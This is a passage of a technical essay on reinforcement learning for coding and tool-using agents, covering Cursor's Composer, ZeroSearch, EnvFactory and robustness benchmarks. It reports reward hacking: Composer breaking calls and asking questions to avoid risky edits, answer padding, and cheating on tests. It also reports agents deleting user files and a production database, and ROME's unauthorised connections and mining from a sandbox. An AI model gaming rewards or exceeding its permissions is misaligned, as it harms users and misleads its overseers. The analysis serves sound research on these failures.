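*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor had deliberately used the same arithmetic for Tab, its autocomplete model. In a simplified example, a suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing gets 0. The best policy is then to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was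 28% higher. A reward of zero for showing nothing makes sense for autocomplete, which should stay silent when it has nothing useful to offer, but a broken tool call doesn't help a user who has asked for a change to their code.

Runs that exceed the length limit raise a similar problem, because some developers discard them too. Cursor's technical report cites earlier work in which discarding these runs made outputs grow too quickly. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them, and it kept them when training Composer 2.

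Discarding failures can also waste useful data. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) divides coding sessions into stretches that users reacted to positively, neutrally or negatively. Plain fine-tuning on all of them averaged 41.8% on three coding tests. Leaving out the negative stretches lowered the average to 37.2%, while reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%. On one of the tests, a method that directly pushes the model away from the negative stretches scored 59.8%, against 54.2% for plain fine-tuning. These methods train on recorded sessions, so a developer can learn from users' reactions without releasing a new checkpoint every few hours.

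### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

Composer's second hack was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. In the example above, if a question earns 0, asking earns more on average than editing whenever the edit has less than an even chance of success.

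Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure, because questions are sometimes the right response. If every question scored −1, the model would guess at the meaning of ambiguous requests and make edits that nobody wanted. A smaller penalty would only change how low the chance of success had to be before the model asked. At −0.2, for instance, asking would score better than editing when that chance was below 40%, whether or not the user's answer would help.

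Jackson and colleagues attribute the problem to a quirk in the reward function that favoured questions no matter how rarely the model edited. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilise the rate, but they don't say what they adjusted. A model with a stable editing rate could still ask at the wrong moments, and timing matters most before a call that it can't undo. The EffectWorld study trains agents to ask for confirmation before such calls.

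### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to do unnoticed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate cheating. Each attempted hack therefore becomes, in effect, a bug report that the company can use to improve the training system.

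This works best for cheating that annoys people quickly and in ways that the company records. Neither of Cursor's examples fits well. The company found the excessive questions by watching the editing rate, and the post doesn't mention complaints. Users may well have complained about the broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaints couldn't be used to penalize the model.

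Users also can't report problems they don't see. If the agent hides an error message instead of fixing its cause, the user may keep the code and move on to the next feature, and the reward will be high. The early ratings of advice in *RLHS* have the same weakness.

Developers can also look for cheating in simulations. The Qwen Team added a check on the quality of its tasks and a monitor that reads what the agent did as well as its final code. On three coding tests, the share of tasks that the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. During simulated training, Cursor noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to correct such habits. Developers don't need live use to catch most of the known tricks, although it provides better evidence of what people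 want than any simulation can.

Live training also exposes users to the model's mistakes as it explores. Dzhulgakov points out that a bad simulated run wastes some computing time, while a bad live run gives someone a bad experience. While Composer was breaking calls, people with difficult requests were getting less help than it could have given them. The tests before each release limit this risk, but they must very rarely miss a serious fault because releases are so frequent. At one release every five hours, if 1% of checkpoints had a serious fault that the tests missed, users would get a faulty one about every three weeks.

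### Where review and version control stop helping

Coding suits this kind of training better than most work does. Programmers expect to review changes before relying on them, and their decisions to keep or reject edits provide feedback with little extra effort. Most use version control, usually Git, which stores earlier versions of a project so that they can restore them. Cursor also takes automatic snapshots of the agent's changes, though it warns in its documentation that these don't replace Git. A bad edit therefore usually wastes some of the programmer's time but does little other harm.

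These protections are incomplete because Git can restore only what the user has committed to its history. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user reported that the agent had deleted uncommitted work with `git restore`. Cursor's staff replied that they knew the agent sometimes ran destructive Git commands.

Terminal commands can affect much more than the project. By default, Cursor asks the user to approve each one, but users can turn this off, and the company warns that its list of pre-approved commands does not guarantee security. Approval also becomes less reliable with repetition because people stop reading the prompts carefully, as Gomes and McPeak observe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Another forum thread, *Critical incident*, describes an agent that went outside the project and deleted a user's Documents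 folder. Cursor's staff explained that on Windows, a permitted command could act anywhere on the disk that the user could.

Calls to live services can affect people who never use the editor. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the company's cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent was trying to fix a credential problem and used an access token it had found, and that the company eventually recovered the data. It also cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

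The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so Composer's live training did not contribute to the accident. But Composer can also run shell commands, and if one deletes a remote database, the user has no edit to review and can't restore the data with Git. A negative reward might make the next checkpoint less likely to repeat the call, but the rental businesses would already have lost their service.

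## ZeroSearch: a language model in place of a paid search engine

Like TRICE's tools, a web search only looks something up, so a bad query does no damage. But search services charge for each query, and a training run can make tens of thousands or more. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) avoids the charge by having a second language model write the search results during training. The team found that agents trained on these made-up results used Google at least as well as agents trained on Google.

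### Learning to search

ZeroSearch starts from the method that Jin, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Search-R1* (2025). The policy reasons about a question in writing, and when it needs information, it puts a query between two markers. A program runs the query and adds three passages to the conversation. The policy can then search again or answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training uses no examples of good searching.

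With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 43.1% on seven sets of factual questions. A model of the same size scored 30.4% when a program searched once and gave it the passages, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search tool.

The policy gradient leaves out text that a tool returned. When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved passages, the average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. A likely reason is that each successful run then also trained the policy to write the passages it had found.

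The team paid no fees for these searches because it ran them on its own 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which doesn't cover later events or the rest of the web.

### Rate limits and blocked pages

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained its policy on the live web instead. The policy attempts each question several times, so it sends searches and page requests in bursts of, for example, 4,096. A service that accepts 200 requests a second needs at least 20 seconds for a burst of that size. The team spread the work over 50 servers, retried failed requests, and reused the results of any query repeated within seven days. Some websites detected the crawler and returned irrelevant text or nothing.

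Such failures also make the reward noisier. If two attempts choose equally good pages and a website blocks one of them, GRPO treats the blocked attempt as worse. *WebSailor-V2* (2025) lists high prices, limits on query rates and inconsistent results as practical problems with live search services.

### Useful and useless results on request

Sun and colleagues had a language model answer questions with a real search engine, and saved its queries and the documents the engine returned. A language model then judged whether each document contained enough information to answer its query. The team labelled the documents that did "useful" and the rest "noisy", and fine-tuned models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write both kinds.

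The simulator is prompted to act as Google and write five documents of about 30 words each. The prompt includes the query, the question the agent is trying to answer, and the correct answer. The word "useful" or "noisy" in the prompt sets which kind of document the simulator writes. For the question of who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, useful results name Tom Dumoulin, while noisy ones discuss prize money and award ceremonies.

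Training begins with mostly useful results and adds more noisy ones over time. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy results is

$$p_i=p_s+\frac{b^{i/m}-1}{b-1}\,(p_e-p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$, normally 4, controls the shape of the curve. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the probability goes from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training it is

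$$p=\frac{4^{0.5}-1}{4-1}\times 0.75=\frac13\times 0.75=0.25.$$

A straight line would already have reached 0.375, so the policy has more time to learn the basics before the results get much worse.

The team compared this schedule with a constant noise probability of 0.5. The schedule gave better average accuracy, 34.5% against 32.6% with one 3-billion-parameter policy and 36.1% against 34.8% with another. But the schedules also exposed the policies to less noise overall. The first policy's noise probability rose only from 0 to 0.25 and averaged about 0.10 over the run, while the second's averaged about 0.35. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of less noise from the benefit of starting with easy results.

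### Rewarding answers by word overlap

At first, Sun and colleagues used exact match as the reward, as in Search-R1. They report that the policy learned to write very long answers to improve its chance of including the right one. (A strict match would give such an answer nothing, so their check was presumably looser.) They switched to the F1 score, which measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one and penalises extra words:

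$$r=\frac{2c}{n_{\text{answer}}+n_{\text{correct}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of shared words, and the two $n$s are the word counts of the agent's answer and the correct one. "Tom Dumoulin" scores $2\times2/(2+2)=1$. A six-word list of three riders that includes him scores $2\times2/(6+2)=0.5$. The measure is crude, since naming a different rider called Tom would also score 0.5.

As in Search-R1, the gradient excludes the returned documents. Including them lowered one policy's average from 36.1% to 34.5%.

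### What 64,000 queries cost

The team's cost example has 64 questions in each step, five attempts at each question and 200 steps:

$$64\times5\times200=64{,}000 \text{ attempts}.$$

Sun and colleagues put the number of queries at about 64,000 too, or one search per attempt on average. They compare the cost of these queries at the rates of SerpAPI, which sells access to Google results, with the cost of renting A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for the 12 hours that training takes. The table gives these costs for a 7-billion-parameter policy and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with each source of results. The last column is for simulators given the same kind of prompt but not fine-tuned.

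| Source of results in training | GPUs for search | Cost | Accuracy | Accuracy, simulator not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B simulator | 1 | $17.70 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| 7B simulator | 2 | $35.40 | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| 14B simulator | 4 | $70.80 | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| Google | 0 | $586.70 | 32.8% | – |

At these prices, Google costs about eight times as much as the largest simulator and 33 times as much as the smallest. Google also charges per query, so its cost would double to $1,173 if every attempt searched twice, as the two sample runs in the paper's appendix do. The simulator has no per-query charge, although longer rollouts would extend the GPU rental. Those GPUs are partly idle while the policy updates, so a developer could save more by sharing one simulator among several training runs.

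The saving depends heavily on the price of search. The $586.70 for 64,000 queries is $9.17 per thousand. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li et al., 2026) lists SerpAPI at $5 per thousand and a competitor, Serper, at $1. At Serper's price, the 64,000 queries would cost $64, less than the 14B simulator. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) estimates that a larger run of 720,000 queries (30,000 questions, eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt) would cost just over $500. At the price in ZeroSearch, it would cost $6,600.

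The 12-hour comparison also leaves out the live searches that supplied the simulator's fine-tuning data. A developer pays for those searches once and can then reuse the simulator in any number of runs.

### How close the simulator comes to Google

Every accuracy figure in the table comes from tests on real Google search, including the figures for policies that never used it in training. Those policies therefore learned something that carries over to real search. Policies trained with the 14B simulator scored 1.7 points higher than those trained with Google, and policies trained with the 7B simulator scored 0.7 points higher.

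These margins are small. The published scores are consistent with six test sets of about 500 questions and one of 72, which would give each average a standard error of about 0.9 points. Sun and colleagues also trained five other models with both the 14B simulator and Google, and the simulator-trained version scored higher each time, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The simulator is therefore probably at least as good as Google for training on these questions, but the evidence that it's better is weaker.

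Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. The 3-billion-parameter policy scored 8.8% before training, and training with even the smallest simulator, without fine-tuning that simulator, raised the score to 29.4%. An instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 25.1% without any such training when a program gave it search results. The untrained policy probably scored low mainly because it failed to call the tool or format its answers correctly, and a policy can learn to do both with almost any source of results.

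### A search engine that knows the answer

In real search, whether the results are useful depends largely on the query. ZeroSearch instead chooses at random, following the noise schedule, whether the results will be useful, and the simulator has the correct answer in its prompt. If the agent sends only "Tour de France", without the year or the placing, a simulator prompted to write useful results can still name Dumoulin. Training therefore rewards precise queries less than training with real search would. The agents' queries worked well enough on Google for these tests, but Sun and colleagues don't measure query quality separately.

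Giving the simulator the answer adds no work for the developer, who already needs it to compute the reward. But the simulator can still get other facts wrong. The useful results for the Tour question put Geraint Thomas third, when he won the race. Excluding the documents from the gradient stops the policy from learning to write them, but the policy still reasons from them during training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team on models that simulate agents' tools, warns that an agent trained on an imitation of real search may come to treat plausible inventions as facts.

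The tasks are also easy to simulate because they are factual questions with answers of a few words, and the agent reads five short extracts and never opens a page. Long research tasks, by contrast, require an agent to compare whole pages, some of them wrong or out of date. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents on model-written documents, cautions that such documents may be cleaner and less varied than real results.

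Because a search doesn't change the data, ZeroSearch's simulator can answer each query without keeping track of earlier ones. For the calendar assistant, a simulated search only has to return plausible entries. But if the assistant deletes entry 204, the simulator has to leave that entry out of every later search. EnvFactory addresses this problem.

### Stored pages and invented worlds

Later projects also avoided live search, but many used a fixed collection of documents instead of having a language model make up the results. In a fixed collection, a bad query finds nothing useful, as it would on the web.

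Qu and colleagues built their own search engine for about 32 million real web pages they had stored. They deleted the page each question was based on, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. Training made 73.2 million tool calls, including 45.8 million searches. Live services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for these calls. A local search took about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds online. At this scale, looking up stored pages is also much cheaper than generating new ones with a model. If ZeroSearch's costs grew in proportion to the number of searches, a 14B simulator would cost about $51,000 for the searches alone, more than the $46,000 that Serper would charge.

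Zhang and colleagues had a model write about 3,600 documents on invented people, places and organisations before training began. They kept a link between two documents only if at least 5 of 15 trial queries found the second one, so every question has an answer the agent can reach. Stored copies of real pages don't guarantee this. If the reference answer is out of date or the stored copy disagrees with it, the agent is penalised for a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues blame such mismatches for the collapse of a Search-R1 training run after about 160 steps.

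The Qwen Team also used invented worlds, but kept a language model as the search engine. It built 1,000 worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 made-up records, and a program calculates the correct answers from those records. The model's search results must be consistent with the database, and no search extract may contain a full answer.

The table compares agents trained by these methods with agents trained on live search. Each row uses a different test, so scores are comparable only within a row.

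| Method | Replacement for live search | Test | Trained without live search | Trained on live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulator given the answer | Seven question sets | 34.5 | 32.8 |
| SearchGym | Invented documents | GAIA | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| SearchGym | Invented documents | xbench-DeepSearch | 49.0 | 32.0 |
| LiteResearcher | Stored web pages | GAIA | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Simulated invented worlds | WideSearch | 50.3 | 45.6 |

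The agents trained with live search score lower in every row, but the search source isn't the only difference between the agents compared. Only ZeroSearch used the same questions for both agents. The SearchGym and LiteResearcher rows compare agents from separate projects, with different questions and training methods, and SearchGym's lead on GAIA is only four questions out of 103. ASearcher, the live-trained agent in the SearchGym rows, also has a version trained on stored pages, which scored lower than the live-trained version on GAIA (26.2 against 38.8) but higher on xbench-DeepSearch (43.0 against 32.0).

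Zhang and colleagues also report that their agents beat ZeroSearch by wide margins on ordinary factual questions, but this comparison looks unreliable. For two models, their ZeroSearch scores on all seven question sets are identical to those Sun and colleagues published for agents that searched Google and were graded by exact match. Zhang and colleagues had their own agents search a copy of Wikipedia and used a language model to grade the answers, which allowed for different wording.

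Still, these results count against Zheng and colleagues' view that good research agents must be trained on the real web. Their agent beat agents trained on local collections by up to 7.2 points, but it predates most of the alternatives in the table.

### What agents learn from invented facts

If an agent already remembers the answer to a real question, it can earn the reward without searching well. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, removed this shortcut by generating societies of fictional people from rules, without a language model. They tested the agents on two versions of the same questions, one about real things and one with invented names. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher on the real version. Training on real questions and a copy of Wikipedia widened the gap to 11 points, and training on the fictional societies closed it.

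Training on real data still gave higher scores on tests that drew on the same 2018 Wikipedia, with 56.7 against 52.2 for this model. On tests based on newer pages, training on fictional data gave higher scores for the two Qwen models but not for the other two.

Agents can also learn shortcuts in rule-made worlds. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions such as "whose hobby is reading" to the questions, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because an unusual detail was enough to find the right page. This habit worked in training but made the agents worse on real questions.

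*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows that a developer can also use a simulator's quirks deliberately. Its simulated search extracts leave out the full answer, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per attempt to 4.0. The agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5, since real extracts often contained enough to answer the question. Opening more pages probably helped on WideSearch, where agents fill in whole tables of facts, but would waste time on a simple question. Search was also the hardest of the seven kinds of environment to imitate. The best model scored 37.8 for the accuracy of its simulated search results, compared with 70.1 for tool calls through MCP.

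*SSRL* (2025) also removes the separate simulator and has the policy write both the queries and the search results from its own memory. The paper reports higher scores than Search-R1 and ZeroSearch. This training can't add facts the model lacks, so the improvement must come from better use of the facts it already has and of the search tool.

Some developers use simulation mainly for experiments. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes an offline search environment for early trials, built from Wikipedia and saved search results, with distracting material left in on purpose. The lab that developed ZeroSearch also tried out training methods for its own research agent in a simulated environment, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The lab found this environment noticeably different from the real web, and did the final training on live search.

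## EnvFactory: synthetic applications and transfer to real ones

Unlike ZeroSearch's search engine, a simulated calendar has to keep track of what the agent has done. Once the assistant deletes entry 204, later searches must leave it out, and trying to open it or delete it again should give an error. An application's *state* is the stored information its results depend on, and a simulated tool has to update it after every call that changes something.

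A language model can simulate an application by reading the conversation so far and making up a plausible result for each new call. It can also write an ordinary program with a database before training starts, and that program then executes the calls. Xu and colleagues' EnvFactory uses the second method.

### Simulators that invent each result

In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate more than 20,000 tools. Another language model wrote the training examples and checked their format and logic. Some examples pair a faulty call, such as one with a missing argument, with a suitable error message. A 72-billion-parameter judge model found that GTM's results met every criterion for 95.5% of single calls and 86.7% of calls in longer conversations, up from 90.3% and 53.0% before fine-tuning.

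The team then trained agents on GTM's results and tested them on real tools. With web search, the agent's best validation score was 0.418, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained on a paid search service, and each training step took 105 seconds instead of 661. As in ZeroSearch, the simulator saw the correct answers. With a simulated retrieval tool unlike any in GTM's own training data, the agent's accuracy reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. An agent that switched to the real tool after 30 steps finished at 0.41, about the same as one that used it throughout. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulated errors. Retrieval doesn't change any data, so the errors presumably built up in the policy.

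None of the tools in these training experiments changes state. The third was a checker for graphics-processor code.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which simulates whole environments. An 8-billion-parameter model receives the task, the history of the run and similar steps from earlier runs. It reasons in writing about what the agent's action would do, then predicts the next state and the reward. The table gives the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter agent, trained with GRPO, in online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and tasks on realistic websites (WebArena-Lite).

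| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the benchmark's environment | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 steps in the benchmark's environment | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Simulation works best here when it is followed by a short period of training in the benchmark's own environment. The result in the "DreamGym only" row also depends on some data from that environment, because Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on runs recorded there.

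Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*, use Qwen3-8B to write the tasks, simulate the user and the tool results, and score each run. As the agent improves, the system makes the tasks harder, for example by adding tools or making the simulated user vaguer. When the agent was also Qwen3-8B, training raised its score on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a function-calling test, from 39.9% to 46.4%.

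Tang and colleagues argue that a simulated weather service doesn't need to report the real weather, because the agent can still learn to choose the tool and read its answer. That argument is weaker for tools that change state, since the agent has to learn what its own actions did. Training with the stateless tools used in their main experiments raised a base model, never trained to follow instructions, from 0% to 7.9% on the multi-turn tasks. Training with stateful tools raised it to only 1.0%. The stateful set was also smaller and harder, so poor tracking of state may not be the main reason for the gap. A judge model nevertheless rated the simulated results of the stateful tools higher, at 4.82 out of 5 compared with 3.77, so results that look realistic to a judge aren't necessarily good for training.

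A simulator can also keep a written summary of the state. In *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model maintains this summary, with entries such as "apples in cart: 3", and consults it before writing each result. Agents use Gecko to rehearse a task before they act, not for training. It raised GPT-4o's score on a set of multi-turn tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%, or to 68.0% without the summary.

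Notes can't supply facts the simulator never had, such as which flights still have seats. For airline and retail tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran read-only calls on the benchmark's actual database and simulated only the calls that change something. With a calendar, this could bring back the original problem, because a simulated deletion doesn't change the actual calendar. A later search would still return entry 204 unless the simulator removed it from the results.

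### How errors build up

Suppose each simulated result is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a run of 30 calls contains no error is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55.$$

For 95% of such runs to be free of errors, each result would have to be right 99.8% of the time. If GTM's 86.7% applied independently to every call, about half of five-call runs and 1% of 30-call runs would be free of errors, although many of the errors in the other runs might be trivial.

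With GRPO, an error in any run of a group affects the update. Eight runs of 30 calls contain 240 simulated results, so at 98% accuracy about five will be wrong, and the chance that all eight runs are free of errors is less than 1%. A simulator's mistake can lower the score of a good run, just as a blocked web page can.

Errors also make training penalize caution, because each extra call is another chance for a run to fail. If any error ruins a run, 96% of two-call runs avoid one, compared with 89% of six-call runs. An assistant that makes four extra checks before deleting something would therefore have a success rate about seven percentage points lower in training, even if those checks would prevent accidents on a real calendar.

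When tools change state, one error can affect everything after it. If the simulator mistakenly brings entry 204 back, later results may include it too. Gecko limits this by using real tools at the end of each turn, which restores the correct state. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with more than 5,000 simulated tools. They replayed recorded results where they had them and used a model to generate the rest. They found that giving rewards at more points in a run could amplify the noise and destabilise training.

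### Building and checking a synthetic application

When an agent deletes a record from a program with a database, the record stays deleted unless the program has a bug. In EnvFactory, language models write these programs. A search agent reads documentation and usage examples online and describes a new application and its tools. A coding agent turns the description into a database design and Python functions that the agent in training can call through MCP.

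A testing agent then writes tests to check that

- the tools match the description
- they load and run
- they return the expected results
- the database changes correctly after each call.

If a test fails, the testing agent reports the likely cause and the coding agent revises the program. This repeats until every test passes or the attempts run out. Building an application took about three minutes and succeeded 92.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues produced 85 applications with 842 tools for areas such as office work, travel and finance.

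Each program can load and save its entire state. It stores the current time as a value instead of reading the computer's clock, and any random choices use a fixed seed. Eight attempts can therefore start from identical calendars, and the same calls give the same results.

These checks compare the program with its description, not with the real service. If the documentation doesn't mention that deleting a meeting emails its guests, the program will probably send no emails and still pass every test. One model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, did most of the describing, coding and testing, so it could also misread the documentation the same way at each step.

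### Tasks and rewards

EnvFactory chooses a set of tools for each task before writing the request. It links two tools if the output of one can serve as the input of the other. For example, a tool for deleting calendar entries needs an entry number that the user wouldn't know, so if EnvFactory picks that tool, it also adds one that can supply the number, such as a search tool.

A language model then writes a scenario, a starting database and a series of user requests. It makes the requests sound more natural by replacing identifiers with phrases like "that meeting" and leaving out steps the agent can work out. Another model attempts the task several times in the program. EnvFactory keeps the best solution as a reference, removes unnecessary calls from it and marks the arguments whose values don't matter.

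The reward combines two comparisons with this reference and a penalty for long runs:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{traj}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the final database is equivalent to the reference one, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises too many calls. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between these terms. Matching calls alone would penalise an agent for making two independent searches in a different order, while checking only the database would reward an agent that did nothing when the user just asked a question. On BFCL, weighting the two comparisons equally gave the best score, 41.4%, and either one alone scored lower.

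The database comparison can detect side effects, such as the loss of Thursday's meeting. But with equal weights, an agent that makes all the reference calls and then deletes an extra meeting could still earn almost half the reward. The length penalty may also discourage checks that the reference solution left out.

### What EnvFactory achieved

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,622 synthetic conversations, then trained them with GRPO on another 953, using eight attempts per turn. The two stages took about 30 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AWM and EnvScaler are projects that also generate programs for training. MCP-Atlas uses real MCP servers, and VitaBench simulates everyday services such as food delivery and travel booking.

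| Training | Applications | Tasks | BFCL multi-turn | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench | VitaBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.3 | 5.2 | 32.3 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 42.3 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 16.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 51.9 | 9.6 | 34.3 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory, fine-tuning only | 85 | 1,622 | 46.5 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 30.8 |
| EnvFactory, complete | 85 | 2,575 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 33.7 | 18.7 | 33.4 |

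(The overall score also includes BFCL's single-turn tasks, on which all five models scored between 84 and 86.)

EnvFactory scored slightly higher than EnvScaler overall, though EnvScaler did better on two of the four tests. But EnvFactory used fewer than half as many applications and less than a quarter as many tasks. Some skills got worse. For example, the model's score on τ²-bench's telecom tasks fell from 21.9 to 13.2.

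Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL multi-turn score from 33.5 to 41.4, while the complete method raised it to 48.5. Making the requests sound more natural added at most one point in a small fine-tuning experiment. Xu and colleagues also trained on 50, 75 and 85 applications, and they interpret the smaller gains from the last increase as diminishing returns. But that increase added only 10 applications, compared with 25 in the previous one, so smaller gains were likely even without diminishing returns.

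Xu and colleagues criticise language-model simulators for inventing facts, but they didn't compare EnvFactory with one. Tang and colleagues compared their simulator with EnvScaler's programs, using reinforcement learning alone. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-8B scored higher when trained with the simulator (46.4 against 44.5), while Qwen3-4B scored higher with EnvScaler (38.8 against 35.6). Both differences are within the margins of error. Training Qwen3-8B took 30 hours with the simulator and 170 with EnvScaler. There's a good argument for running real code when tools change state, but the benchmark scores don't yet show a clear advantage for it.

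### Learning a simulator's mistakes

Random simulator errors mostly make training noisier, but the policy can learn to depend on an error that the simulator makes every time.

Tang and colleagues include the user's goal in the prompt that produces tool results. This can reward vague calls, much as ZeroSearch's simulator can reward vague queries. For example, if the assistant asks to delete "budget review" without giving an entry number, the simulator may report that it deleted the empty copy, because its prompt includes the user's goal of removing a duplicate. A real calendar might instead delete the first match, which is the meeting with twelve guests.

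A bug in a program can have the same effect. If the program's delete function reports success even when the entry doesn't exist, the assistant has less reason to check the number. The bug appears in all eight runs, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

The policy can also come to rely on the simulator leaving out problems that real applications have. A local program rarely times out or rejects a call for exceeding a rate limit. Xu and colleagues also removed failed tool calls from their fine-tuning data. Robotics researchers address this kind of gap with *domain randomisation*. They vary the simulator during training, for example by changing friction or sensor noise, so that the policy can't rely on one exact version.

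### Adding disturbances

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied this idea to tool calls. They took 199 single-turn tasks from five benchmarks and added 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a bug report or a published study. Across 21 models, the average drop in accuracy depended heavily on the type:

- Typing errors and reworded text cost less than 5 points.
- Extra tools with duplicate names or similar functions mostly cost 10 to 20 points.
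- Misleading names and descriptions, such as a costly tool with "Budget" in its name, cost about 40 points.
- Runtime errors, such as a timeout, a refused login or a garbled response, cost about 30 points.

Larger models weren't reliably better. In one family, runtime errors cost the 8-billion-parameter model 29.6 points and the 32-billion-parameter model 39.6.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 4,000 disturbed tasks. They left out runtime errors because the training compared each call with a reference without executing it. The table compares this model with the original and with one trained on undisturbed tasks. The lower rows show the model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks minus each reported drop.

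| Test condition | Original model | Trained on undisturbed tasks | Trained on disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Errors and rewording in text | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Extra tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading names and descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Compared with ordinary training, training on disturbances recovered about 26% of the loss from misleading descriptions and 27% of the loss from runtime errors. The second figure is more surprising because the model never saw a runtime error in training. Zhou and colleagues attribute the recovery from runtime errors to persistence, as the model was more likely to make another call after an error instead of giving up.

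The last row also suggests that ordinary training made the model worse at handling runtime errors, from 37.1% to 32.3%. This would be expected if the policy had learned to rely on tools never failing. Part of the recovery therefore reverses this decline.

The benchmark gives full credit for calling the correct tool again after an error. This is sensible for a lookup but can be unsafe for a payment. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may charge the customer twice. Checking the account first would be safer, but the benchmark has no state to check.

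### Which agents met real services

AgentRobustBench imitates the faults of real services, but its errors come from the test software. The studies of DreamGym, CM2, Gecko and the free 8-billion-parameter simulator also used only benchmarks, most of which are simulations. An agent that does well on a simulated benchmark has transferred what it learned in one artificial environment to another.

GTM tested its agents on real tools, including a commercial search service, but those tools couldn't change anyone's data. EnvFactory tested its agents on real servers through MCP-Atlas, though connection problems limited the test to 30 of the 36 servers and 291 of the 500 tasks. The published percentages imply that the 8-billion-parameter model completed 15 tasks before training and 40 afterwards, so some of what it learned in the synthetic applications carried over to real servers. EnvScaler's model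 of the same size completed 28, and the gap between 28 and 40 could be partly chance. At 4 billion parameters, the models trained with each method both completed 29.

The six missing servers include Slack and Google Workspace, where a wrong call can message a colleague or delete a meeting. For the remaining servers, Xu and colleagues report how much of each task the agents completed, but not whether the agents changed anything they shouldn't have.

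## ROME: when actions in a training sandbox reached real systems

An agent in one of EnvFactory's applications can call only the functions that the application offers. A coding agent needs more freedom because it has to install packages, compile programs and run commands that developers can't list in advance. Developers therefore train it in a sandbox, which runs real code but limits what that code can reach. In December 2025, a team at Alibaba reported that these limits had failed while it was developing a coding agent called ROME. Its paper, *Let It Flow*, describes unauthorised connections and cryptocurrency mining that the team traced to an agent's tool calls during training.

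### What a sandbox provides

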